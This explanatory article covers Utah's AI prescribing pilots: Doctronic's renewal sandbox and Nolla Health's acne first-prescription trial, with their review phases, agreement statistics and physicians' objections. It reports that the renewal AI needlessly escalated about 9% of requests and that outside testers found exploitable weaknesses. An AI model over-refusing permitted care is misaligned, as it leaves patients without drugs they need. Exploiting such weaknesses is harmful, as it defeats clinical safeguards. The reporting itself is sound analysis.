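# From AI refills to AI first prescriptions: Utah's approval of Nolla Health

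## How can Utah let an AI system take part in prescribing?

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI system assesses residents aged 18 and over with mild or moderate acne and starts them on prescription creams and gels. Patients use a phone app and don't have to visit a doctor, but physicians check every prescription at first and only a sample later. Nolla Health, the company behind the app, calls the trial the first in the US in which a state regulator has authorized AI to issue initial prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

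Nolla Health is the trading name of Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary, Magic Health Services, LLC. In a press release, Nolla Health (2025) described itself as a Norwegian startup that had treated more than 50,000 patients abroad before opening its US headquarters in New York.

Two state agencies allowed the trial. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) runs Utah's AI pilots, and the Division of Professional Licensing (the Division) licenses physicians and pharmacists. They signed a contract with the company, which relaxes some of the state's licensing rules for a limited time and on conditions. The agencies did not change the law or give the software a license.

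### Why prescribing takes a license

Utah Code's *Unlawful and Unprofessional Conduct* contains the rules that stand in the way. Anyone who issues a prescription without authority from a license or a statutory exemption breaks the law, as does anyone who helps them. A licensed professional also breaks the law by knowingly letting someone else use that professional's authority to practice. Before prescribing, a physician must also gather enough information to establish a diagnosis, identify the patient's other conditions and spot contraindications, which are reasons a treatment would be unsafe for that patient. Liability is generally strict in proceedings that the Division brings, so the Division need not prove carelessness or bad intent.

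An AI system holds no license, so a company that let one send orders to a pharmacy would violate the first of those rules, and a physician who signed the orders could violate the rest. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that Utah officials waived the requirements. Utah could waive only its own requirements, however, and whether federal law permits the pilots is a separate dispute.

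How much these rules matter depends on the kind of order. In a pharmacy refill, the pharmacist dispenses the next supply from a prescription that still has repeats left, without a new decision by a prescriber. In a renewal, the repeats have run out or the prescription has expired, so a prescriber must issue a new authorization for a drug the patient already takes. An initial prescription is the first order for a drug and is based on a new diagnosis and a choice among treatments.

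People often confuse refills with renewals, as do many news reports. Doctronic, the first company whose AI Utah allowed to renew prescriptions, described the practical problems this causes in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The company wrote that patients often ask a pharmacy for a refill without realizing that the prescription has expired, so the pharmacist has to contact the prescriber for a new one. Doctronic is a New York startup that has offered a free health chatbot since 2023 and sells video visits with physicians for $39. Its AI can renew about 190 common drugs in Utah, but a human doctor must write the first prescription, as Axios reported in *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

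That last condition matters because of the duty to diagnose. When Doctronic's AI renews a drug for high blood pressure, a clinician has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the drug, so the AI only has to check whether anything has changed. Nolla's AI can prescribe for acne without a clinician having first done either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore classes Doctronic's pilot under "prescription refill pilots" (meaning renewals) and Nolla's under "care pathway pilots", in which an AI system assesses a new complaint, grades it under a fixed protocol and recommends treatment. The Office writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that starting a treatment "carries higher clinical responsibility", and says it therefore applies closer scrutiny and narrower limits to care pathway pilots.

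### The contract that relaxes the rules

In 2024, the Utah Legislature passed S.B. 149, now Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). The act created the Office within the state's Department of Commerce and gave it a "learning laboratory" to run, a program for studying AI and advising lawmakers on how to regulate it. The program's main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract among a company, the Office and the agency that regulates the company's field. The agreement, which officials also call a sandbox, lets the company use an AI product "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". Such agreements are available in any field where a state rule impedes the use of AI, from dentistry to law.

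Under the act, a company must first show that it has technical expertise, enough money to meet its obligations during the test, a plan for monitoring risks, and a test whose scale and length suit those risks. The product must also offer potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the identified risks of relaxed enforcement. This is a fairly low bar, because the company need not prove that the benefits will outweigh the risks. If the agencies agree, the contract must set out who may use the product and where, what safeguards apply, which rules the state relaxes, what the company must tell consumers, and what it must report. The Office must audit the company throughout the contract.

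The Office cannot grant any of this alone. The head of the agency responsible for the field must also sign, and for prescribing that is the director of the Division. This second signature matters most legally, since the Division would otherwise take action over unlicensed practice. It is a limited check, though, because the Division and the Office are both part of the Department of Commerce.

In Doctronic's contract, the relief is a promise by one regulator not to act, limited to one company and one task. During the pilot, the company's AI may authorize renewals to licensed Utah pharmacists, and the Division promises not to take enforcement action against that use as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The Division also promises not to pursue a provider merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, provided that the provider does not deal directly with the patient or another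 health care provider. Other laws still apply, including those that let an injured patient sue.

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, the Office's director, said the state can let a firm run a business "kind of different from the normal regulations for a little while" and judge whether it could be beneficial. Under the act, a first agreement can last up to 12 months. The company can ask for another 12 months at least 30 days before the agreement ends, and the Office may grant two such extensions, so a pilot can run for at most three years. Doctronic signed its contract before the Legislature amended the act in 2026, and that contract provides for only one extension.

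The Office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right to stay in the program. Once an agreement ends, the ordinary rules apply to the company again. Only the Legislature, or the licensing agency through rulemaking, could make a lasting change to those rules, and the pilots are meant to supply evidence for that decision. The Office reports its findings and any recommended legislation to a committee of lawmakers before November 30 each year.

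Under the act, signing an agreement does not amount to endorsement or approval by the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the contract with Nolla, repeats this disclaimer. Nolla may state facts about the deal in its publicity but may not imply that Utah endorses the company or its technology. The state has been less careful in its own publicity. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the first pilot in a news release headlined *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and a patient who saw that headline would be unlikely to guess that the state took no position on the product.

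### Who examines a proposal

Because the terms of each contract decide so much, it matters a lot who reads the proposal before anyone signs. The Office describes four steps for clinical pilots in its published answers.

1. The Office reviews the scope: what part the AI would play in diagnosis or treatment, which rules the company wants relaxed, how risky the use looks, and where the paperwork is thin.
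2. Independent clinicians, in practice or formerly so, judge whether the protocol is sound medicine and whether its safeguards match its risks. The Office's own advisory network takes part as well.
3. The proposal goes to an AI working group of the Medical Licensing Board, the panel that advises the Division on physicians, and to other licensing boards where they are relevant.
4. The company revises its proposal in light of the comments, usually over several rounds. Revisions can change which patients are eligible, when the AI must hand a case to a human, and which drugs are on the formulary, the closed list from which the AI may prescribe.

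As a rule of thumb, the Office is less willing to test a use at all when a wrong answer would cause greater harm or harm that is harder to undo. Every prescribing pilot so far excludes controlled substances, and the program has not included emergency care.

The advisory network includes clinicians, health-policy academics, a state legislator and a partner in an investment firm, according to a partial list in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy prepared for the Board. In the same slides, the Office asks the Board for help with about 40 new pilot proposals. That is a heavy load for volunteers, if they are volunteers. The Office has also published a *Call for Reviewers* (2026) seeking health professionals for a standing roster.

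The Board became involved only recently. Several medical professionals reviewed the Doctronic pilot before its launch, but the working group did not yet exist when the parties signed the pilot's contract in 2025. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the Board's 14 members wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. The two directors declined the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also reminded the Board that its role is advisory, and invited its members to comment on future proposals and look at the pilot's data.

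By the time Nolla launched, the Board was more involved in the process, and Boyd told KSL that members had helped develop the acne pilot. The Board still has no veto, so the Division can sign a proposal over its objection. The Office now promises that outside evaluators will also vet proposals on clinical and technical grounds, but it describes this as a requirement for new proposals.

### From the first renewal to the first prescription

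Prescribing was not the sandbox's first use. The trade publication Government Technology lists earlier agreements with ElizaChat and with Dentacor, the latter on AI in dental care. The prescribing pilots followed in this order:

- October 23–24, 2025: Doctronic, the Office and the Division sign their agreement.
- December 2025: Doctronic's renewal service goes live.
- January 6, 2026: the Department of Commerce announces it.
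- Early April 2026: Utah signs with Legion Health, whose AI may renew some psychiatric drugs but may not diagnose or start treatment, as TechRepublic reported in *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).
- October 5, 2026: Nolla's acne pilot begins. News of two more approvals comes out the same week, for August AI (renewals) and Expect Fitness (pelvic floor therapy for women).

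Nolla's pilot appears to have started on or about October 5, 2026, although accounts differ. KSL reported that it began on Monday, October 5, the day of the company's announcement. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) puts the launch in September but says the one-year term ends on October 5, 2027. Under the contract, Nolla's 12 months start on the day it has both made the AI available to customers and notified the Office in writing, so that end date implies an October start. September may simply be when the parties finished the paperwork. Doctronic's terms were less favorable because its 12 months started at signing, more than a month before the first patient could ask for a renewal.

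The August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not begun by October 8. Expect Fitness, like Nolla, is a care pathway pilot, but its AI will draw up exercise and care plans rather than prescribe drugs. Vaidya (2026) wrote in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three new pilots could eventually supply treatment without human review. For Nolla, that would mean most individual cases go unreviewed, since physicians are still to check a sample of its prescriptions even in the last stage.

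## What does Doctronic's AI decide when it renews a prescription?

Doctronic's AI decides whether a patient should get another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply of a drug at the dose already prescribed. It refers the case to a physician if it finds a problem or can't tell whether there is one. Deciding whether to renew still takes medical judgment, because a drug that suited a patient last year can harm them now.

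### From login to pharmacy

Doctronic tells its customers that the patient and the pharmacy must both be in Utah, and its website checks the patient's location first. The patient then has to prove who they are. In January 2026 this meant uploading an ID and a selfie, according to *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), an update from the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems. The identity check also stops people from opening multiple accounts to collect the same drug several times. Before the AI discusses the prescription, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with an AI, how the company will use their data, and where to complain.

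Under Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the patient must next prove the earlier prescription by photographing an old label or the pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient's ID. If it can't, the request stops and the patient gets a technical support address. If the name matches, the software checks Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

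Doctronic seems to have changed this step. In its patient guide, *Prescription refills*, people select the drug and the software verifies it against their pharmacy history, with no mention of a photo. Healthesystems reported that co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the database covers about 95% of pharmacies. It could therefore miss a recent change at a pharmacy it doesn't cover.

The AI then interviews the patient by chat. The contract requires it to cover eight points:

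1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route (by mouth, for example)
2. the condition the drug is for
3. whether the drug is working
4. new side effects or other changes in how the patient responds to it
5. other medicines and supplements that might interact with it
6. recent changes in the patient's health, and whether the patient has had any lab tests that were due
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

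Doctronic checks for interactions, allergies and contraindications by looking them up in First Data Bank, a commercial drug database. Other decisions depend on how the AI interprets what the patient types. For example, "I get a bit dizzy sometimes" could mean nothing, or that the dose is too high.

If everything looks fine, the AI approves the renewal. It must send the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug, or the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The contract doesn't define those thresholds. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point.

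Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. The company charges $4 per renewal. The AI doesn't always renew drugs that are normally eligible. When an Axios reporter in Salt Lake City asked for one, the AI refused and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor. The reporter had refilled the drug recently, which may explain the refusal.

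### Which drugs it can renew

The formulary attached to the contract has 192 numbered entries in nine groups. Most are drugs that people take for months or years.

| Group | Examples | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and blood pressure | Lisinopril, atorvastatin | High blood pressure, high cholesterol |
| Blood thinners | Apixaban, clopidogrel | Preventing clots and heart disease |
| Metabolic | Metformin, levothyroxine | Diabetes, underactive thyroid |
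| Mental and brain health | Sertraline, donepezil | Depression, Alzheimer's disease |
| Inflammation and pain | Albuterol, naproxen | Asthma, pain |
| Digestion and nutrition | Omeprazole, folic acid | Acid reflux, vitamin deficiency |
| Eyes | Latanoprost, olopatadine | Glaucoma, eye allergies |
| Women's health | Norethindrone, estradiol | Birth control, menopause |
| Men's health | Tamsulosin, sildenafil | Enlarged prostate, erectile dysfunction |

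The Office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate that the formulary listed in a headache pill with acetaminophen and caffeine. That leaves 190 of the 192 drugs, although published counts vary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 191. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also has 190 drugs, but it includes flecainide and leaves out a lidocaine patch that the contract lists. That list may predate the removal of flecainide.

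The contract rules out new prescriptions, changes to a treatment plan (including the dose) and controlled substances (drugs such as opioids and stimulants that the law restricts because people misuse them). The list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine lab monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), so a patient with diabetes can renew metformin pills but not insulin. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company left injectables out for safety and hopes to add some later.

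The rule about lab monitoring still allows renewals of some drugs that doctors manage with lab tests, such as levothyroxine, which they normally adjust using thyroid tests. In the same memorandum, the Office lists thyroid tests among the results that can inform a renewal, and kidney tests as relevant to metformin. It also proposed that patients on three of the listed blood thinners have current lab results on file before Doctronic renews them. The formulary excludes some drugs that need close monitoring, but an out-of-date blood test could still matter for many of the drugs it includes.

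### A patient on a blood-pressure drug

Suppose a doctor diagnosed a 38-year-old woman with high blood pressure two years ago and put her on 10 mg of lisinopril a day. Her prescription now has no refills left. The AI relies on three decisions her doctor made: that she has high blood pressure, that lisinopril is a good drug for it, and that 10 mg is the right dose. It doesn't compare lisinopril with the alternatives. If the diagnosis was wrong, the AI could easily renew the prescription anyway.

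The AI has to judge for itself whether anything has changed and whether it is safe to continue the medication. The decision is easy if a patient's pharmacy record matches what she says she takes, her readings at home are normal, she has no side effects, she takes nothing else and she isn't pregnant. The AI can then approve another 90 days.

It becomes harder if one of her answers changes:

- **She is pregnant.** Lisinopril can injure a fetus, so she needs to come off it and probably needs another drug. The AI can't prescribe one, so a physician has to take over.
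- **She feels faint when she stands up.** The dose may now be too high, but the AI can't lower it.
- **She has started taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee.** Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and together with lisinopril it can strain the kidneys. People buy it without a prescription, so the pharmacy record may not show it. The AI has to ask, and she has to remember.
- **Surescripts shows a 20 mg prescription from last month.** Somebody has changed her treatment, and the AI must escalate the case.

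The AI is right to refuse in each of these cases, but refusing too often also does harm. If it turns her away over a trivial symptom and she can't get an appointment for weeks, she may run out of a drug she needs. So the AI has to tell a warning sign from an ordinary complaint, which is also most of what a doctor does at a routine renewal.

The AI may need to confirm even facts that were established when the drug was first prescribed. Propranolol, for example, is on the formulary for high blood pressure, migraine, anxiety and tremor. Whether it is working depends on why the patient takes it, and a pharmacy record doesn't reliably show the diagnosis. The AI therefore has to ask the patient for the reason and check that it makes sense.

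### What the pharmacy record leaves out

A case where nothing looks wrong is more worrying. Suppose the same patient had a blood test last week, and her doctor's office called to tell her to stop lisinopril because her potassium was too high. The doctor hasn't written a new prescription, so her pharmacy record still shows the old one. If she misunderstood the call or thinks the advice was temporary, she will appear stable to the AI, and her prescription will match the pharmacy record.

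Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has picked up, but not why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened since, a gap the Office described in its memorandum. A full medical record may also show lab results, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a note that a doctor stopped the drug. It may include a new diagnosis that the patient doesn't think to mention, such as bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant.

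The Office still decided against requiring a full record, mainly because many ordinary renewals happen without one. In busy clinics, a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors often renew drugs for people they have never met. Utah pharmacists can supply a 30-day emergency refill, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. A strict requirement would also shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to an estimate the Office cites.

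The Office acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, but a text chat offers neither advantage. The pilot also deals mostly with chronic disease, where a patient's history matters most. As a compromise, the Office recommended that Doctronic urge patients, on their first or second visit, to share their medical records or book a free video appointment, and record the reason if they declined. The patient in the example could decline both and still get her lisinopril.

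The Office also proposed extra checks for some riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and upcoming procedures. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the case would go to a physician. For chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, the Office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90. It also wanted to bar the AI from renewing short courses of steroids, since a patient who needs a second course may need a new assessment.

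Doctronic and Utah officials have described renewing prescriptions both as administrative work and as medical judgment. Doctronic's proposal to the state called renewals "repetitive administrative tasks", and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy used similar language on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the Utah Department of Commerce announced that the AI would take part in "medical decision-making", and by May the Office was writing that Doctronic was, in practice, exercising clinical judgment. The company's executives also consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Medical judgment is the more accurate description because, although the paperwork is routine, nobody can answer the eight questions in the contract without making a judgment about the patient's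 health.

Doctors let prescriptions expire partly to bring patients in for a check-up, as *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out, and an easy online renewal removes that reason to visit. The contract limits how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician in person or by video, but it doesn't set a number and leaves the limit for each drug to "the accepted standard of care".

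### When a physician checks the decision

The pilot has two main modes. At first, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy (prospective review). Later, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians check some or all of them afterwards (retrospective review).

The original contract divided physician review into three phases. Physicians would review every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, then every renewal afterward for the next 1,000 patients, and finally 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes only two phases in its published answers. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but under the original contract physicians would review all of them.

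The Office has since changed the rule for leaving the first phase. It says the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each drug group advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and the Office must still approve the move. If those groups are the nine in the contract, the AI can't send every kind of drug on its own until physicians have reviewed at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The Office doesn't date the change, but Fortune was already reporting a threshold of 250 per category in January.

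The change closes a loophole. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly common drugs could have freed the AI to renew blood thinners without a physician's prior approval. But the groups are still broad. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, was in the same group as atorvastatin, a cholesterol pill, and correct decisions about atorvastatin would have shown very little about how well the AI handled flecainide. Taking flecainide off the list solved that problem for one drug, but other uncommon drugs could still leave prospective review based on decisions about more common ones.

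Doctronic is supposed to show more than volume. The contract requires it to track how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with the AI and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but sets no passing rate for any of these. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing told the Medical Licensing Board in April that when a physician and the AI disagree, reviewers re-examine the case and score the risk to the patient.

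Doctronic must label each renewal as coming from an AI, and in every phase a pharmacist who doubts one can send it to a company physician. This check matters more once the AI sends renewals directly, because the pharmacist may then be the only professional who sees the order before the patient takes the drug.

Doctronic advertises that its AI has the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The contract allows for that eventually, but the pilot was still in its first phase after about seven months.

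## What had the renewal pilot shown by the time Utah approved Nolla?

By October 2026, the renewal pilot had shown that Doctronic's physicians usually agreed with its AI about whether to renew a drug, and the Office had reported no serious safety incidents. It hadn't shown that the AI could safely renew prescriptions alone, because at last report physicians were still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Most of the public evidence comes from a single data sheet that the state published in May, which covers the pilot's first five months.

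### How often physicians agreed with the AI

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. It passed the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Doctronic's own physicians then judged both kinds of decision. For every 100 requests, the published percentages work out roughly like this:

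| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal is appropriate | 66 |
| Renew | More information needed first | 6 |
| Pass to a physician | Right to pass it on | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 9 |

The state's headline figure of 91% agreement covers only the first two rows. Across all four, the AI and the first physician agreed about 85% of the time. The AI was too cautious more often than it was too quick to renew. But the six cases in the second row matter most for safety, because the AI would have sent the order when a physician wanted something else first, such as a lab result.

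The state also reported a figure of 97%, which Fierce Healthcare described as the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. A second physician looked at a case only when the first asked for more information. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in about two thirds of these disputes. Some of the first physicians may well have been too strict. But this method can only raise the score, because second physicians didn't review the undisputed renewals and might have objected to some of them.

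The State of Utah went further in its slides for the Medical Licensing Board, saying that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be a good result, since doctors often differ on borderline cases. But measuring it would require two physicians to judge the same random set of cases, and the published second reviews cover only cases already in dispute. The Office may have better data that it hasn't released.

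Agreement can also miss errors caused by missing information, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. For example, the patient whose doctor phoned to tell her to stop lisinopril might not mention the call. The AI would then find nothing wrong, a physician reading the same chat and pharmacy record probably wouldn't either, and the case would count as a success. In a letter to the Board in June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It wanted evaluators to check whether the AI misses significant problems or contributes to medication errors. That would probably require following patients after their renewals, and no such results are public.

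The number of renewals isn't public either. Fierce Healthcare described the sample only as small. Doctronic's contract requires it to tell the Office every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, so the state should have the total. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the range would narrow to about 89% to 93%. The reported results also combine all the drug groups, although each group is supposed to leave the first phase separately.

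The AI may also change. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The Office wrote in the data sheet that less overcaution would eventually improve access to care, but "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Waiting seems sensible, because the AI escalated about 19 cases correctly for every nine it escalated needlessly, and a looser setting could approve some requests that should be escalated. Physicians would then have to measure agreement again, because the 91% figure applies to the more cautious version.

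No newer figures seem to have come out before Nolla's launch. Yesil (2026) still quoted 91% and 97% in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* on October 12, a week after the acne pilot began.

### Incidents, benefits and progress

About three months after the renewal service went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update based on two monthly reports from Doctronic. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also used a published scale of medical risk to grade the cases in which its AI and a physician disagreed. The grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", but the Office didn't publish how many cases received each grade.

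These grades are reassuring, but Doctronic assigned them itself, and they describe what might have happened without a physician's review. A physician saw each case before the order went out, so the lack of serious incidents is evidence about the AI and a physician working together rather than the AI alone.

As a rule of thumb, if nobody is seriously hurt in a pilot of 250 renewals, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80. That would be far too high for a routine service.

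The Office also had a report from outside testers who had tried to make the system misbehave. They found potential weaknesses that a bad-faith user might exploit. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops (fixed rules that block the AI from prescribing) prevented it from supplying controlled substances.

There is less evidence of benefits. When the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot, it said the state was tracking whether patients got their drugs on time and kept taking them, as well as access, satisfaction, workload and cost. It promised to share the findings publicly. The Office later said that it and Doctronic had agreed to concentrate on safety data first, and that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support in several languages and convenience for some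 pharmacists. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but gave no numbers.

No drug group is publicly known to have left the first phase. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but neither the company nor the state appears to have announced that move before Nolla's launch. Either no group had reached 250 prescriptions, or the Office had not yet approved the change.

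### The 99% claim

Doctronic's best-known figure comes from a study it released in July 2025, before the pilot began, in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of cases. The figure doesn't concern renewals. Deseret News (2026) reported when the pilot launched that Doctronic had given the result to Utah's regulators. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the data impressed the Department of Commerce.

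Doctronic summarized the study in the proposal attached to its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The researchers compared the AI's conclusions with those of the board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged that the AI did better in 36.1% of them. The summary doesn't include how often the clinicians did better, although Doctronic attached the full study.

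The treatments matched much more often than the diagnoses. If the percentages cover all 500 visits, the diagnoses differed in 95 of them, and the treatment plans still counted as matching in at least 91 of those 95. This can be legitimate, since a patient with a cold and a patient with a mild sinus infection may both be told to rest, drink fluids and take a painkiller. But the 99.2% depends heavily on how similar two plans had to be to count as a match, which Doctronic's summary doesn't define.

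An urgent-care visit also differs from a renewal, where another clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. An AI could be very good at recognizing sinus infections and still fail to ask a patient on a blood thinner about bruising.

If anything, the study is closer to a first prescription than to a renewal, and for a first prescription the 81% for diagnosis would matter as much as the 99.2%. But it tested Doctronic's AI on urgent-care complaints, so it is very weak evidence about how well Nolla's AI treats acne.

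Company scientists, including both co-founders, wrote the study. Perrone reported in July 2026 that no one independent had reviewed it and that it was the only publication about Doctronic's technology. The company planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later that year. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The first such data came out about five months after the service went live and showed an agreement rate of 91%, or 85% with escalated cases included.

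### The Board's objections and the state's answers

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent its letter on April 20, before the state published those results. (Perrone dates the letter to March.) Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed it. Boyd and Division director Mark Steinagel replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

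**The state didn't consult the Board before the pilot began.** Members wrote that they learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and that people with medical backgrounds must review every such proposal beforehand. The directors said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that many of their suggestions had gone into it, but didn't dispute that the state had left out the Board. Alan Smith, the Board's chair, told Perrone that the message to members had been "no, you don't have a say in it". The state has since partly conceded the point by setting up a working group with the Board.

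**Renewing a drug takes clinical judgment.** According to the Board, each renewal requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. The directors answered that the AI makes a comparable assessment and that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase. The pilot is supposed to find out whether the AI's assessment is comparable, so the physician's approval is the only part of this answer that offers much reassurance, and it applies only during the first phase.

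**Patients could stay on the wrong drug.** The members warned that people who keep renewing without an assessment may spend months or years on outdated or inferior treatment. The directors said that patients must see a physician, in person or remotely, "at regular intervals". This was their weakest answer, because the contract doesn't say how long those intervals are. Smith told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed.

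The Board wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review proposals, but it offered no evidence of an improper motive. The directors replied that the state has no interest in any company's finances and doesn't promote private companies. Their reply covers only the state's motives, and Doctronic has a financial interest in automating more renewals.

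The directors refused to suspend the pilot, citing the physicians' reviews and the Office's power to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state had the better argument on suspension. Suspending the pilot in April would have removed little of the risk of an AI acting alone, because the AI wasn't yet acting alone. That reasoning no longer holds for any drug group that moves to the second phase.

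The directors also objected to the Board's process, writing in a footnote that under the state's open-meetings law, the Board can issue such a letter only through a public meeting.

The American College of Physicians later took a position between the two, urging the Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there was independently validated evidence that they were safe and effective. Opposing that move seems better than opposing the whole pilot, because physicians could keep reviewing renewals and collecting data in the meantime.

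### Should renewals require a full health record?

Critics had also objected that Doctronic's AI works from pharmacy records and the patient's own account. On May 6, about two weeks after the directors' reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) issued a memorandum on whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record from an ordinary, in-person provider. Its reasoning went in five steps:

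1. **A full record would help.** It fills gaps that a pharmacy record leaves.
2. **Many ordinary renewals happen without one.** By 2021, about 96% of US acute-care hospitals (excluding federal ones) and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records, but their systems often don't exchange information well. A strict rule would therefore hold Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet.
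3. **Those services aren't fully comparable.** A chat can't replace an examination, and a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.
4. **Four things offset some of the risk.** These are the restricted formulary, state oversight with physician review, the harm that patients suffer when they miss their drugs, and the benefits that the pilot might demonstrate. The Office cited an estimate that people not taking their medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year.
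5. **The state could choose among three policies.** Option A would require either a record from another provider or a free telehealth appointment. Option B would make Doctronic recommend these but let the patient decline. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

The Office recommended Option B. It argued that Option A would add little safety, since the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most and physicians were checking every renewal. It also thought Option B would give Doctronic about as much information as several ordinary services have, and that the data from the pilot would probably be worth the remaining risk.

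The argument about physician checks has the same flaw as the directors' reply to the Board, because the checks are due to loosen. The argument about the formulary is hard to reconcile with the end of the same memorandum, where the Office proposed new conditions for drugs still on the list. Patients on apixaban and two other blood thinners would need current lab results, a physician visit at about day 90, and a physician review twice a year after that. Patients taking prednisone long-term would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter. The Office evidently thought that a patient's recent history mattered a great deal for these drugs.

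The new conditions are a better answer to the Board than the one it got in April. They replace "regular intervals" with dates for some of the riskier drugs. The Office wrote that concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards had prompted the conditions. The State of Utah later listed better health-record requirements among its improvements to the pilot, so it seems to have adopted some version of Option B.

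The comparison with ordinary services is fairer for some patients than for others, because their alternatives differ. Doctronic may well be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise get a covering doctor clearing a long queue of requests, or no renewal at all, but it probably isn't for one whose doctor has known them for ten years.

Five months before Nolla's launch, the Office wrote that the real-world safety and effectiveness of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because the people who choose such a service may differ from other patients. That uncertainty is a good reason to run a pilot.

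### Do the results support first prescriptions?

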